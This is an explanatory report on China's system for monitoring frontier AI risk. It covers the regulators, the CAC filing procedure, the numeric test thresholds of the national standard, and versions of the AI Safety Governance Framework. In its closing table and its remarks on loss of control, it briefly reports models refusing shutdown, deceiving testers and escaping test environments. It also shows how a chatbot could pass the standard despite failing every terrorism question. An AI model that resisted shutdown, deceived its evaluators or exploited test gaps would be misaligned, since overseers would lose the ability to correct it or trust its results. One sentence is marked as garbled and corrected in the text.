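# How the Chinese state monitors frontier AI risk

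## The Chinese bodies that watch AI, and what they are told to look for

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments follow these models because the abilities that make them useful, such as finding faults in software or reasoning about chemistry, could also help an attacker break into a power grid or build a weapon. Officials in China and elsewhere also worry about loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts outside effective human oversight. To monitor these risks, a state needs to know what each model can do, who offers it to the public, what has already gone wrong with it, and what foreign developers are about to release.

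China divides the work of monitoring AI risk among several ministries, regulators, standards committees and research institutes. Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, said that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026 (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot also build advanced models, and have released many of them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese bodies can mostly study the leading American models only from outside.

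### The bodies and their supervisors

Nine bodies come up repeatedly in this work. It helps to know who supervises each one and how it gets its information.

| Body | Answers to | Where its information on AI comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online content, data and AI services | The Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, whose office it also is | Documents that companies file before a public launch, security assessments, incident reports |
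| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | The State Council, China's cabinet | Contacts with the industry it promotes, and its own research institutes |
| Ministry of Public Security, the national police | The State Council | Criminal investigations and inspections of network operators |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian intelligence and security service | The State Council | Intelligence and counter-espionage work |
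| TC260, the national technical committee that drafts cybersecurity and AI safety standards | The Standardization Administration of China, with guidance from the CAC | The companies and researchers in its working groups |
| CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team | The CAC | Reports of software flaws and of attacks on networks |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank and testing body | MIIT | Its own tests of models, and the members of the industry alliance whose secretariat it runs |
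| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Its own management, with backing from the Shanghai city government | Its own experiments on models |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Unclear | Its member institutions and foreign counterparts |

The CAC has the widest power over AI companies. The American state-funded broadcaster VOA reports in *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* that Chinese authorities can require providers to undergo security assessments, register their algorithms, control prohibited content and correct faults. This power matters because developers publish few safety results. VOA cites a SemiAnalysis review of 857 Chinese model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found public safety results for the specific model in only 3.6% of cases. The count excludes private tests, whose results are available only to a body that can demand them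 or run the tests itself.

### Four degrees of closeness to the state

Chinese statements about AI risk come from sources with very different standing, but foreign readers often attribute them all to "China". Four levels are enough to distinguish the sources: regulators, state institutes, government-backed laboratories and independent groups.

A regulator, such as the CAC, makes rules and can punish companies that break them. The documents it publishes in its own name are government policy.

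A state institute belongs to a ministry and does technical work for it, but cannot issue rules. The most important one for AI testing is CAICT. Another is the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, also under MIIT. In July 2026 it began recruiting companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports, citing the centre's notice, that the benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. Such a notice shows what a ministry's experts consider worth measuring, but does not require companies to take the test.

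A government-backed laboratory relies largely on public support and sets more of its own research programme. Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes papers on dangerous capabilities under its researchers' names, and it has no authority to demand anything from a developer. It is still close enough to the CAC that one of its researchers, Wang Yingchun, explained the second version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework on the regulator's website when that version came out in September 2025. He called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap", China Daily reported.

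Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes discussions of AI safety, is the main example of an independent group, meaning one that is neither part of the state nor its contractor. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, offers some of the closest readings of official documents in English. Concordia AI operates under Chinese law, which limits its independence, but its judgements are its own and do not commit any ministry.

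Some bodies are hard to place on this scale. TC260 is an official committee, but companies do much of the work in it. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended the May 2026 meeting of its AI safety working group, which discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). The AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) is nominally an industry body, but its secretariat is CAICT, a former MIIT vice minister chairs its strategic committee, and a serving deputy director-general of the ministry attended its February 2026 plenary, according to the guest list in SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*. Companies probably find it hard to distinguish the alliance's requests from the ministry's.

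### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English writing on AI, "safety" usually concerns harm a system causes by accident or misbehavior, and "security" concerns protection against attack or misuse. A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean either, or state security, and translators have to choose an English word. TC260, a cybersecurity committee, uses "safety" in the English version of its framework. In China Daily's account of his article, Minister Chen proposes an "AI security supervision platform".

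The main practical consequence is that "AI risk" includes political content. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, traces China's early AI rules to officials' concern with "content security", by which they meant that AI output should not undermine the information environment that the Party manages. The 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to carry out *anquan* evaluations, which the study finds serve mainly to prevent politically sensitive output.

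TC260's September 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies sort incidents into content security, data security and cyberattacks, and grade them on four levels. The most severe level includes AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. Providers are to monitor a model's inputs, outputs, parameters and traffic in real time, contain incidents by measures such as suspending the service, and notify regulators of significant ones. The content category also includes models that share hacking techniques, so providers can report a political rumour and attack code through the same channel. AI Safety in China found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in the guidelines and nothing on loss of control or other dangerous misuse, though it suggests that the same procedures could later be used for those risks.

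The state has added new risks to its list while keeping the first, information content. In a commentary on the second version of the Framework, Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the Party's focus on "information content risks" as unwavering, while the drafters added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and effects on the labour market. Minister Chen's article of September 2026, in a magazine that the CAC publishes, also combines content risks with others. He warned that hostile forces use generative AI to spread political rumours, which he called a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security". He also warned that AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems, that foreign agencies use AI to gather sensitive data, and that Chinese users leak such data by typing it into foreign products.

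When a Chinese model is reported to have passed a safety assessment, this may mean mostly that it declines to discuss certain subjects. The MIIT centre's planned benchmark, for example, covers content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. None of these six dimensions is by name a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack or evade its operators.

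"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控), another common term in official texts, is similarly broad. It can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, according to Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China. She made the point in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists that DigiChina, a Stanford University project, published in July 2026.

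### The instructions from the top

Official documents mentioned control over AI before it became a priority. In September 2021 an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical norms that included always keeping AI under human control. Carnegie Endowment (2024) treats this as the first hint of frontier safety in Chinese policy, but cautions that the norms were soft law from one ministry and did not necessarily reflect the leadership's views.

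In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee set out its economic and social programme for the next five years at a meeting known as the Third Plenum. Its decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", but did not specify which risks it had in mind. The goal appeared alongside public safety matters such as pandemics and cybersecurity, which suggests large-scale harm, but as Singer and colleagues point out, the official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. Officials could therefore find support in the decision whether or not they wanted to work on catastrophic risk. A senior official from Jiangsu Province later argued in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, for research on "frontier safety technology".

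In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, held its second study session on AI. The official readout warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. This is the clearest order to monitor AI risk in the series, and TC260's emergency guidelines followed five months later. At the same session Xi Jinping, China's leader, told officials to face up to the gaps in Chinese technology and to build an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline of Chinese AI policy, describes the demand for an independent system as a response to foreign export controls.

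The instructions entered law and planning through two texts in October 2025. The legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law, adding an Article 20 under which the state supports AI research, improves ethical guidelines, and strengthens risk monitoring, evaluation and *anquan* oversight. Because the article is in the chapter on support and promotion, which describes what the state will do, AI Safety in China reads it as a policy signal that creates no new obligation for developers and addresses no particular risk, not even the use of AI in cyberattacks. That month the Central Committee also adopted its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, which call for spreading AI through the economy and strengthening its governance through better laws, rules for applications and ethical guidelines. A five-year plan directs ministries and local governments, and companies acquire duties only when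 one of those bodies turns part of the plan into a rule.

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026) went further in public than he had before. He said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He also used the term "loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控). Arcesati writes that Xi had raised the danger in January, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general, and that Shanghai was his first known use of the term for AI specifically. Xi also called for new laws, technical systems to monitor risk, and emergency response mechanisms.

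The specialists in the DigiChina forum differ on how much to read into Xi's speech. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, sees a real if subtle shift. She argues that while Chinese models lagged, decision-makers thought the dangers of the underlying models were remote and regulated applications instead. Now that those models are approaching the frontier, she says, the leaders are engaging with the risk. She leaves open whether their motive is strategic or opportunistic. Arcesati doubts that Xi meant what Western safety researchers mean. She points to an essay published a day before the speech in the Party's main theoretical journal, which uses human control in a broader sense, to mean preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. The best evidence against her view is Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, since an inherent risk would arise in the model itself.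 On the wording alone, Arcesati's caution seems right, because the speech leaves room for work on misbehaving models but doesn't make it the priority.

*(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "On the wording alone Arcesati's caution seems the safer reading, since the speech gives officials licence to work on misbehaving models without making that work a priority.")*

In October 2026 the Party leadership and the State Council issued guidelines with 19 measures on industry and technology, and again called for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, the three systems the Politburo had named eighteen months earlier. VOA's explainer describes the guidelines as a policy direction that leaves standards, enforcement and corporate responsibilities to government agencies.

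None of these texts, from the Third Plenum decision to the October guidelines, puts an enforceable duty on AI developers. Party decisions bind officials, who have to show that they are carrying them out. Companies must instead follow administrative rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI services and the labelling of AI content. Some guidance falls between Party decisions and these rules, such as the CAC's joint guidelines of May 2026 on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. The Straits Times reports that these guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and call for developers to be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent.

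A stronger rule may be coming. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, according to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. The draft would ban the export of AI with strong offensive cyber abilities, including escaping a sandbox (a sealed test environment) or copying itself. It would require a licence for frontier models that meet any of several criteria, including two trillion parameters, 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or a top-ten place on a leaderboard. Officials would need to know these facts about each model to apply the controls, so the state would have a new reason to measure models.

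Chinese companies have begun to adjust before any export ban is in force. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that Alibaba had released its latest flagship model without its weights and that Tencent had cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release. The timing is consistent with a response to the draft ban, but American developers were also restricting their most cyber-capable models, and Tencent's chief AI scientist said models were nearing the point where they could do real harm.

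### Why China has no single AI safety institute

No Chinese body combines the task, staff size and official standing of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks. The British government announced the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. It began with a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

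One reason China chose a network over a single national institute is that it already had several candidates. CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence were all evaluating models, and in 2024 rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be bidding to become the national institute. Singer and colleagues argue that a network let the government avoid choosing between them. Authority over AI is also split, since the CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Science and Technology all shape the rules. A strong testing agency might also have led to requirements that slowed Chinese developers when the leadership wanted growth from AI, though this is an inference about motives. Canada, France and India chose networks as well.

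The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Just before the launch, DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) identified it as the apparent Chinese equivalent of the foreign institutes. Its eight founders are Tsinghua University, Peking University, CAICT, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the China Center for Information Industry Development, another MIIT body. The association's Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the English order.

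The Association's main job is to represent China in talks with foreign experts and institutes. At its launch it called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. In July 2026 it gathered more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants for a closed workshop in Shanghai, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, opened the workshop by naming three categories of frontier risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of human thinking. He also presented his team's progress on automated evaluation.

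It does not license models or collect company filings. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it tested models itself, though its members test them under their own names. They also found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, and its website existed only in English. Some of this may have changed, but the 2026 workshop still presented evaluation as the work of member institutions.

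The Association's tie to the government remains vague. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who introduced the Association abroad, wrote that it had government support. Singer and colleagues could not establish which department gave that support, but suggest it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the state economic planner. The Association's experts have better access to the government than its formal status implies. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, for example, advises the State Council. The leadership has now ordered monitoring and warning systems twice, but the October 2026 guidelines do not settle which agencies will operate them, so it is undecided whether any of these experts will help run them.

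## Generative AI filing: what companies must report before a public launch

Filing (*bei'an*, 备案) is the procedure by which a company submits a generative AI service to the CAC before offering it to the public in China. The company may launch only after the CAC has accepted the service, so filing works much like a licence, although the word suggests a simple notification. The CAC had accepted 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to its *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026). Filing probably brings Chinese regulators into contact with more AI developers than any other procedure does.

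### From the algorithm registry to the Interim Measures

China's earlier register covers algorithms. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and apply to software that ranks, filters, pushes or generates content for internet users, such as short-video feeds and search results. *A Full Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), by three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explains that a provider must file its algorithm and assess its security if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". This roughly means that many people could receive or spread views through the service. Rules in force since January 2023 extended the filing duty to providers of software that generates text, speech, music, images or virtual people, and to the firms that supply the underlying technology.

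The public entries in this registry are short. In one batch, which the Chinese technology site ChinaZ reproduced in *CAC Publishes Fourth Batch of Deep Synthesis Algorithm Filings*, each entry gives the algorithm's name, the company and its role, the product, the purpose and a filing number. The entry for phone maker vivo's large language model also lists summarising, translating and writing code as capabilities, but gives no information about the model's size, training or test results.

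In July 2023 the CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect that August. Under the Measures, companies file the service as a whole. A filing usually has to explain where the model came from, its training data, what the service can do, and how the company controls content and other risks, according to *Has Your Company Completed Its AI Filing?*, an article on the legal site Mondaq. Filing a service does not replace filing an algorithm, and some companies have to do both.

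### Who must file and who is exempt

The Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt research, development and use that do not reach the mainland public, regardless of how capable the model is.

For most companies the answer depends on what they do with a model:

- A company whose employees use a chatbot at work, or which runs a question-answering tool only for its own staff, has no duty to file or register. Data protection law still applies to what the staff type in.
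- A company that builds a filed model into its own app, usually through an API (an interface through which one program calls another), must register the app with the local cyberspace office. Registration is lighter, because the model has already gone through filing.
- A company that trains its own model must file before it offers the model to the public. So must a company that runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers and sells the service under its own name.

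It is not always clear whether a company that modifies a filed model must file or only register. A company that writes prompts for the model or connects it to a document library normally only has to register, but one that retrains it may have to file. Mondaq notes that regulators have published no numerical threshold, and suggests looking at whether the model's weights or abilities have changed substantially and whether the company now controls the result independently.

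These rules leave out some advanced models. A developer can train a model and use it internally for months, for instance to write its own code, without filing anything. A company that sells access only to foreign customers also seems to fall outside the Measures. This gap could grow, since *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of expert reports for the Asia Society, an American think tank, says foreign demand has become the main source of growth for Chinese AI services. It is unclear whether a developer must file if it releases a model's weights without running a service. The national standard for filing describes a provider as someone who offers a service through interactive or programming interfaces "etc.", and a download is neither kind of interface.

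The Measures apply to foreign services that reach users in mainland China. Article 20 directs the CAC to have the responsible agencies take technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese rules, which usually means blocking them. Several American developers also bar Chinese users. A foreign company can file through a Chinese subsidiary to launch lawfully. Global Times' *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China* reports that a Shanghai company belonging to Apple completed the filing on 8 July 2026. Samsung was on the same list of filings. Apple's service in China will also use Alibaba's model Qwen.

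### From the security assessment to the published list

A provider first assesses its service, or hires an outside evaluator to do so, and collects the results and records. It then applies through the cyberspace office of the province where it is based. The provincial office reviews the application and can ask for more material, and the CAC in Beijing makes the final decision. The local office alone handles the registration of apps built on a filed model.

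The CAC announces newly filed services about every two months. After launch, the provider must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product page. Phone makers now report these numbers too. The Chinese technology site ITHome found in *Chinese Records for the iPhone 15 Pro and Later Models List AI Filing Numbers* (2026) that three such numbers had been added to Apple's device records in September 2026.

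Apple's filing number ends in 202506160057. If the first eight of those digits are a date, the application entered the system on 16 June 2025, almost 13 months before the CAC accepted it. Neither Apple nor the CAC has confirmed this reading, and a filing that involves a foreign company and a Chinese partner may take longer than most. Still, a wait that long would suggest that the review can significantly affect a company's plans.

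### What the national standard requires

The regulations require companies to assess their services, and a technical standard describes how. TC260 published the first version, TC260-003, in February 2024. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. "GB/T" means that the standard is recommended, and its test methods appear in an appendix "for reference". But according to its introduction, the standard supports filing and registration, so applicants have good reason to treat its numbers as requirements.

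*Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives the full text of the standard. CSET's editors doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and update models so quickly. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the standard, together with CNCERT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

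The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups:

- Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information.
- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, region, gender or age.
- Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets.
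- Seven concern the rights of individuals, including their health, privacy and reputation.
- Two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine, finance and critical infrastructure.

An MIIT research centre that helped draft the filing standard is planning a safety benchmark with the same number of risks and categories as the standard, so it may well reuse this list.

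The provider first checks its training data. It samples each source before collecting from it and must reject the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which the standard defines by the first four groups of risks. It samples again after collection and filters all the data before training. A provider that uses foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard does not define "reasonably".

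To test the model's answers, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that could draw out risky content. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 types of political and discriminatory risk, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130 questions, and the company decides how to distribute the remaining 870. It must update the bank at least once a month.

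The provider also writes two banks of at least 500 questions each to test when the model refuses. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, including questions on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A provider therefore can't pass by making its model refuse every political question, because the model has to answer many of them in a way that the assessors accept.

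The table shows the smallest permitted sample for each check and the number of failures that would still pass, calculated from the standard's percentages.

| Check | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people (for each type, such as text or images) | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable | 2% of the sample |
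| Answers to risky questions, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

Other requirements cover the running of the service. The provider must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords to help detect prohibited content, and update it weekly. It must suspend users who repeatedly enter such content, offer a way to complain, monitor what users type for attacks on the model, and regularly check the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make it misbehave on a particular input. The monitoring and backdoor checks protect the model from attackers, but they do not measure whether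 it could help someone carry out an attack.

### One chatbot on the standard's sample

Suppose a company wants to launch a Chinese-language chatbot. It writes 2,000 risky questions, the minimum, and draws 1,000 of them at random. Human assessors then read the chatbot's answers and mark each one that contains any of the 31 risks.

To pass this check, the chatbot must give acceptable answers to at least 900 of 1,000 questions. The company repeats the check with software, using the same threshold. The chatbot must also refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that it should refuse, and at most 15 of 300 that it should answer.

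The standard tolerates a seemingly generous one failure in ten on questions written to provoke bad answers, partly because it defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing. Keyword filters and other software can still block a bad answer before a user sees it, so the public service should fail less often than the model does in the test.

A chatbot can reach the overall pass mark despite a serious weakness in one area, because the standard sets no separate pass mark for each type of risk. If the question bank contains the minimum of 50 questions on the promotion of terrorism or extremism, a random draw of half the bank would include about 25 of them. The chatbot could fail all 25, plus 75 questions on other topics, and still pass. The refusal test may also miss the problem. If its bank has the minimum of 20 questions on terrorism out of 500, a sample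 of 300 would include about 12. The chatbot could answer all 12 and still pass, because it is allowed to answer 15 questions it should refuse. In practice a reviewer who noticed this would probably object, but the chatbot would still meet the numerical requirements.

The result is useful evidence about political, discriminatory and other prohibited content, but very weak evidence about dangerous capabilities. A model that can't write a working cyberattack and one that can but declines when asked directly could both answer all 1,000 questions acceptably. The assessors see only how the model responds to the company's own questions. The standard does not require them to give the model software tools, try to get around its refusals, or measure how much it helps a skilled attacker.

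The 31 risks do not explicitly include cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control. A company could include many questions about making weapons, which could fall under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws", but the test would only show that the model refuses to help, not whether it could. CAICT's separate tests come closer to measuring capability.

### How many services have filed

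Filing began in 2023. Qwen's filing number in Apple's device records ends in 20230901, which appears to stand for 1 September 2023. The CAC began publishing its national list in April 2024, and comparable totals start then. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services at the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year, implying a total of 302 at the end of 2024.

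The later figures all come from CAC announcements. Mondaq reported the total for April 2026, and the business news outlet Yicai reported the totals for June and August in *988 Generative AI Services Have Completed Filing as of 30 June* (2026) and *124 More Generative AI Services Completed Filing in July and August* (2026).

| Date | Services filed with the CAC | Apps and functions registered locally |
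|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The number of filed services roughly quadrupled in 22 months. It grew by 497 in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Registrations grew faster, from 105 to 955.

These totals count services, so they are a poor guide to how many advanced models China has. One company can file several services, as Alibaba did with Qwen and its image generator Tongyi Wanxiang. Graylin found that the number of models on show at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai had fallen sharply from more than 100 a year earlier, as weaker developers dropped out. Filings rose over the same period. The list mostly tracks the spread of AI into ordinary products and does not show which few entries have models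 near the frontier.

### Enforcement and new rules in 2026

The main change in 2026 was in enforcement. On 30 April the CAC announced a four-month campaign against misuse of AI applications. *CAC Launches Four-Month Campaign on AI Applications*, from the Hong Kong outlet HK01, lists the targets for the opening phase, with failure to file or register first. The list also includes unsafe training data, weak content filters and poor safety management of open-source models. A similar campaign in 2025 had already targeted unfiled models, according to Mondaq's *China's Key Developments in Artificial Intelligence Governance in 2025*.

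According to *CAC Advances First Phase of Campaign on AI Applications* (2026), a CAC statement carried by the state news agency Xinhua, the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products by early July and had removed nine open-source datasets. The CAC did not say how many of the products had failed to file and how many had broken other rules. Huawei had also added a filing check to its app store, so the store may now reject an unfiled app before a regulator sees it.

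Local offices have also pursued companies that thought a supplier's filing covered them. In one such case that Mondaq describes, a company had added a filed model to its product through an API. Inspectors told it to complete the missing procedure. Registrations rose from 68 in May and June to 133 in July and August and 224 in September and October. The campaign probably explains part of the rise, though more companies were also adding AI to their products.

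The second phase of the CAC's campaign focused on content. In September, the CAC reported that it had dealt with more than 49,000 accounts for offences such as fake disaster footage, impersonation of public figures and altered versions of classic novels, according to *CAC Cracks Down Again on AI Misuse* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

Filing also spread to new kinds of product. In July the CAC announced seven services that run on phones, and in September it announced three more. Phone services are harder to supervise because the model may run without a connection to the provider. The standard therefore requires software on the device that reviews output, keeps safety logs and can upload them once the phone is online. The CAC's latest list includes one service that imitates human conversation and companionship, a category with separate rules that took effect in July.

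In July 2026 the CAC opened a second consultation on its draft revision of the *Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services* (2026), the general rules for websites and apps. United Daily News reports in *China Revises Internet Rules to Cover Speech, Accounts and AI* that the draft would require AI training data to come from lawful sources and training to be in line with "socialist core values". It would also require foreign organisations that provide internet services in mainland China to follow the relevant laws, and the CAC, the telecoms regulator and the police to share information. The consultation closed on 2 August with no date set for adoption. None of these AI provisions would add a test for dangerous capabilities.

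### Does filing help the state watch frontier risk?

Filing can help the state monitor AI because it puts developers in contact with officials before launch. A developer that wants Chinese users has to identify itself and describe its model and training data. This gives the CAC a list of developers, and few other governments have a comparable one. If a serious problem later appears in a filed model, the CAC knows which company to call.

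The CAC's powers also extend beyond the application. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to cooperate with inspections. On request, they must explain the source, scale and type of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work, and give inspectors technical help. An official who suspected that a chatbot could write dangerous malware could use this article to question the provider.

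TC260's emergency guidelines also cover reporting after launch. A provider should immediately report a more serious type of incident, such as a large data leak, if it occurs five times in 24 hours or affects more than 10,000 users. The campaign statement also praised MiniMax for blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software, so the CAC already receives some information about cyber misuse.

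Many Chinese experts think China has a fairly complete set of AI rules while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter article by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries. American participants replied that state laws, such as California's SB 53, and existing consumer protection rules also apply to AI. They were more worried about future agents that deceive people or escape control. The Chinese side mostly discussed filing, content compliance and copyright.

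This difference in priorities is the main weakness of filing as a way to monitor frontier risk. Graylin, who spoke to contacts close to the Chinese regulators, found comparatively little attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and wrote that laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with rules. His account rests on conversations at one conference, so it could miss work that officials don't discuss with visitors. But the standard's public list of 31 risks reflects the same priorities.

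A model can also pose risks before any filing is due, while its developer is still training it or using it internally. The standard requires some records from training, including safety tests and checks for backdoors, but the provider assembles them for assessment and no one has to send them to the CAC during training. The standard does not require developers to report how much computing power they used, which is one of the criteria in the proposed export controls.

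The record can also fall behind the model after launch. The standard calls for a new in-house assessment after an important update but does not itself require a new filing. In September and October 2026, the CAC reported a change to the details of only one filed service. Apple's records still identify Qwen by its 2023 filing number, though Alibaba has released several generations of the model since then. The CAC may receive updates that it doesn't publish, but the public number is little help in identifying which version people are using.

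Filing seems most useful as a directory of companies and a legal basis for questioning them. It would detect a dangerous capability only if officials went beyond the standard and asked for different tests. They could do this without a new law, since TC260 can add risks to the standard and Article 19 already lets inspectors demand explanations. Public evidence that they have done so is lacking. According to Mondaq, penalties in AI cases in 2025 mainly concerned content management and missing filings or registrations.

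## The AI Safety Governance Framework, from version 1.0 to 3.0

TC260, the committee behind the filing standard, also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists a much broader set of AI risks and pairs them with countermeasures. The committee has issued a new version every September since 2024, during the national cybersecurity week. The Framework covers dangers that filing leaves out, such as AI that helps people build weapons and models that escape human control, but no company has to follow it.

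### Who writes it

According to the official account, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, CNCERT organised the drafting of version 2.0 with AI institutes and companies, under the guidance of the CAC. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements, along with universities, research laboratories and the technical organisations closest to the government. Some of the companies that build China's leading models therefore helped to describe the risks of those models.

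The official announcement of 3.0, Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026), names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre as drafting bodies and does not mention CNCERT. All three work under the CAC, so the regulator's influence over the text has probably changed little. According to a commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, 26 institutes, universities and companies took part.

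Companies are not legally required to follow the Framework. But Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster CCTV that regulators can judge companies against version 3.0. He also expects companies to follow it because customers will trust them more if they do. If he is right about regulators, an inspector who questions a provider under the generative AI rules could take the questions from the Framework.

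### The three versions compared

Version 1.0 divided risks into inherent risks, which come from the technology itself, such as biased training data, and application risks, which come from its use. The consultancy Asia Growth Partners lists the areas of application as networks, the real world, people's thinking and ethics. Version 2.0 added derivative risks, meaning wider effects on society and the environment, such as job losses and energy use. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the change this way, as does Wen. But Geopolitechs counts three groups in version 1.0 as well, perhaps because that version's ethical risks already covered some social effects.

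| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Inherent and application risks | Inherent, application and derivative risks | The same three, with separate headings for agents and for robots and other embodied AI |
| Loss of control | A scenario that the drafters could not rule out for future AI | A sharper scenario, a principle on preventing loss of control, and emergency stops | Reported cases of models refusing shutdown, deceiving testers and escaping test environments |
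| Weapons misuse | Access to nuclear or biochemical weapons knowledge | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile knowledge, with a call to keep sensitive data out of training | OhmyNews's commentary describes 3.0 as covering the catastrophic risks in the American debate, with no detail on weapons |
| Open-weight models | Little discussion | Defects that spread to later models, and "malicious models" trained by criminals | Safeguards that users can remove and developers cannot repair everywhere; the CCTV interview also mentions prohibited uses |
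| Agents | No separate heading | No separate heading | Four types of risk and an appendix on managing them |
| Monitoring (recommended) | General advice to developers, providers and users | More than 30 measures across the life of a system, including logs | Self-assessment, outside checks and spot checks by regulators, as officials describe it |

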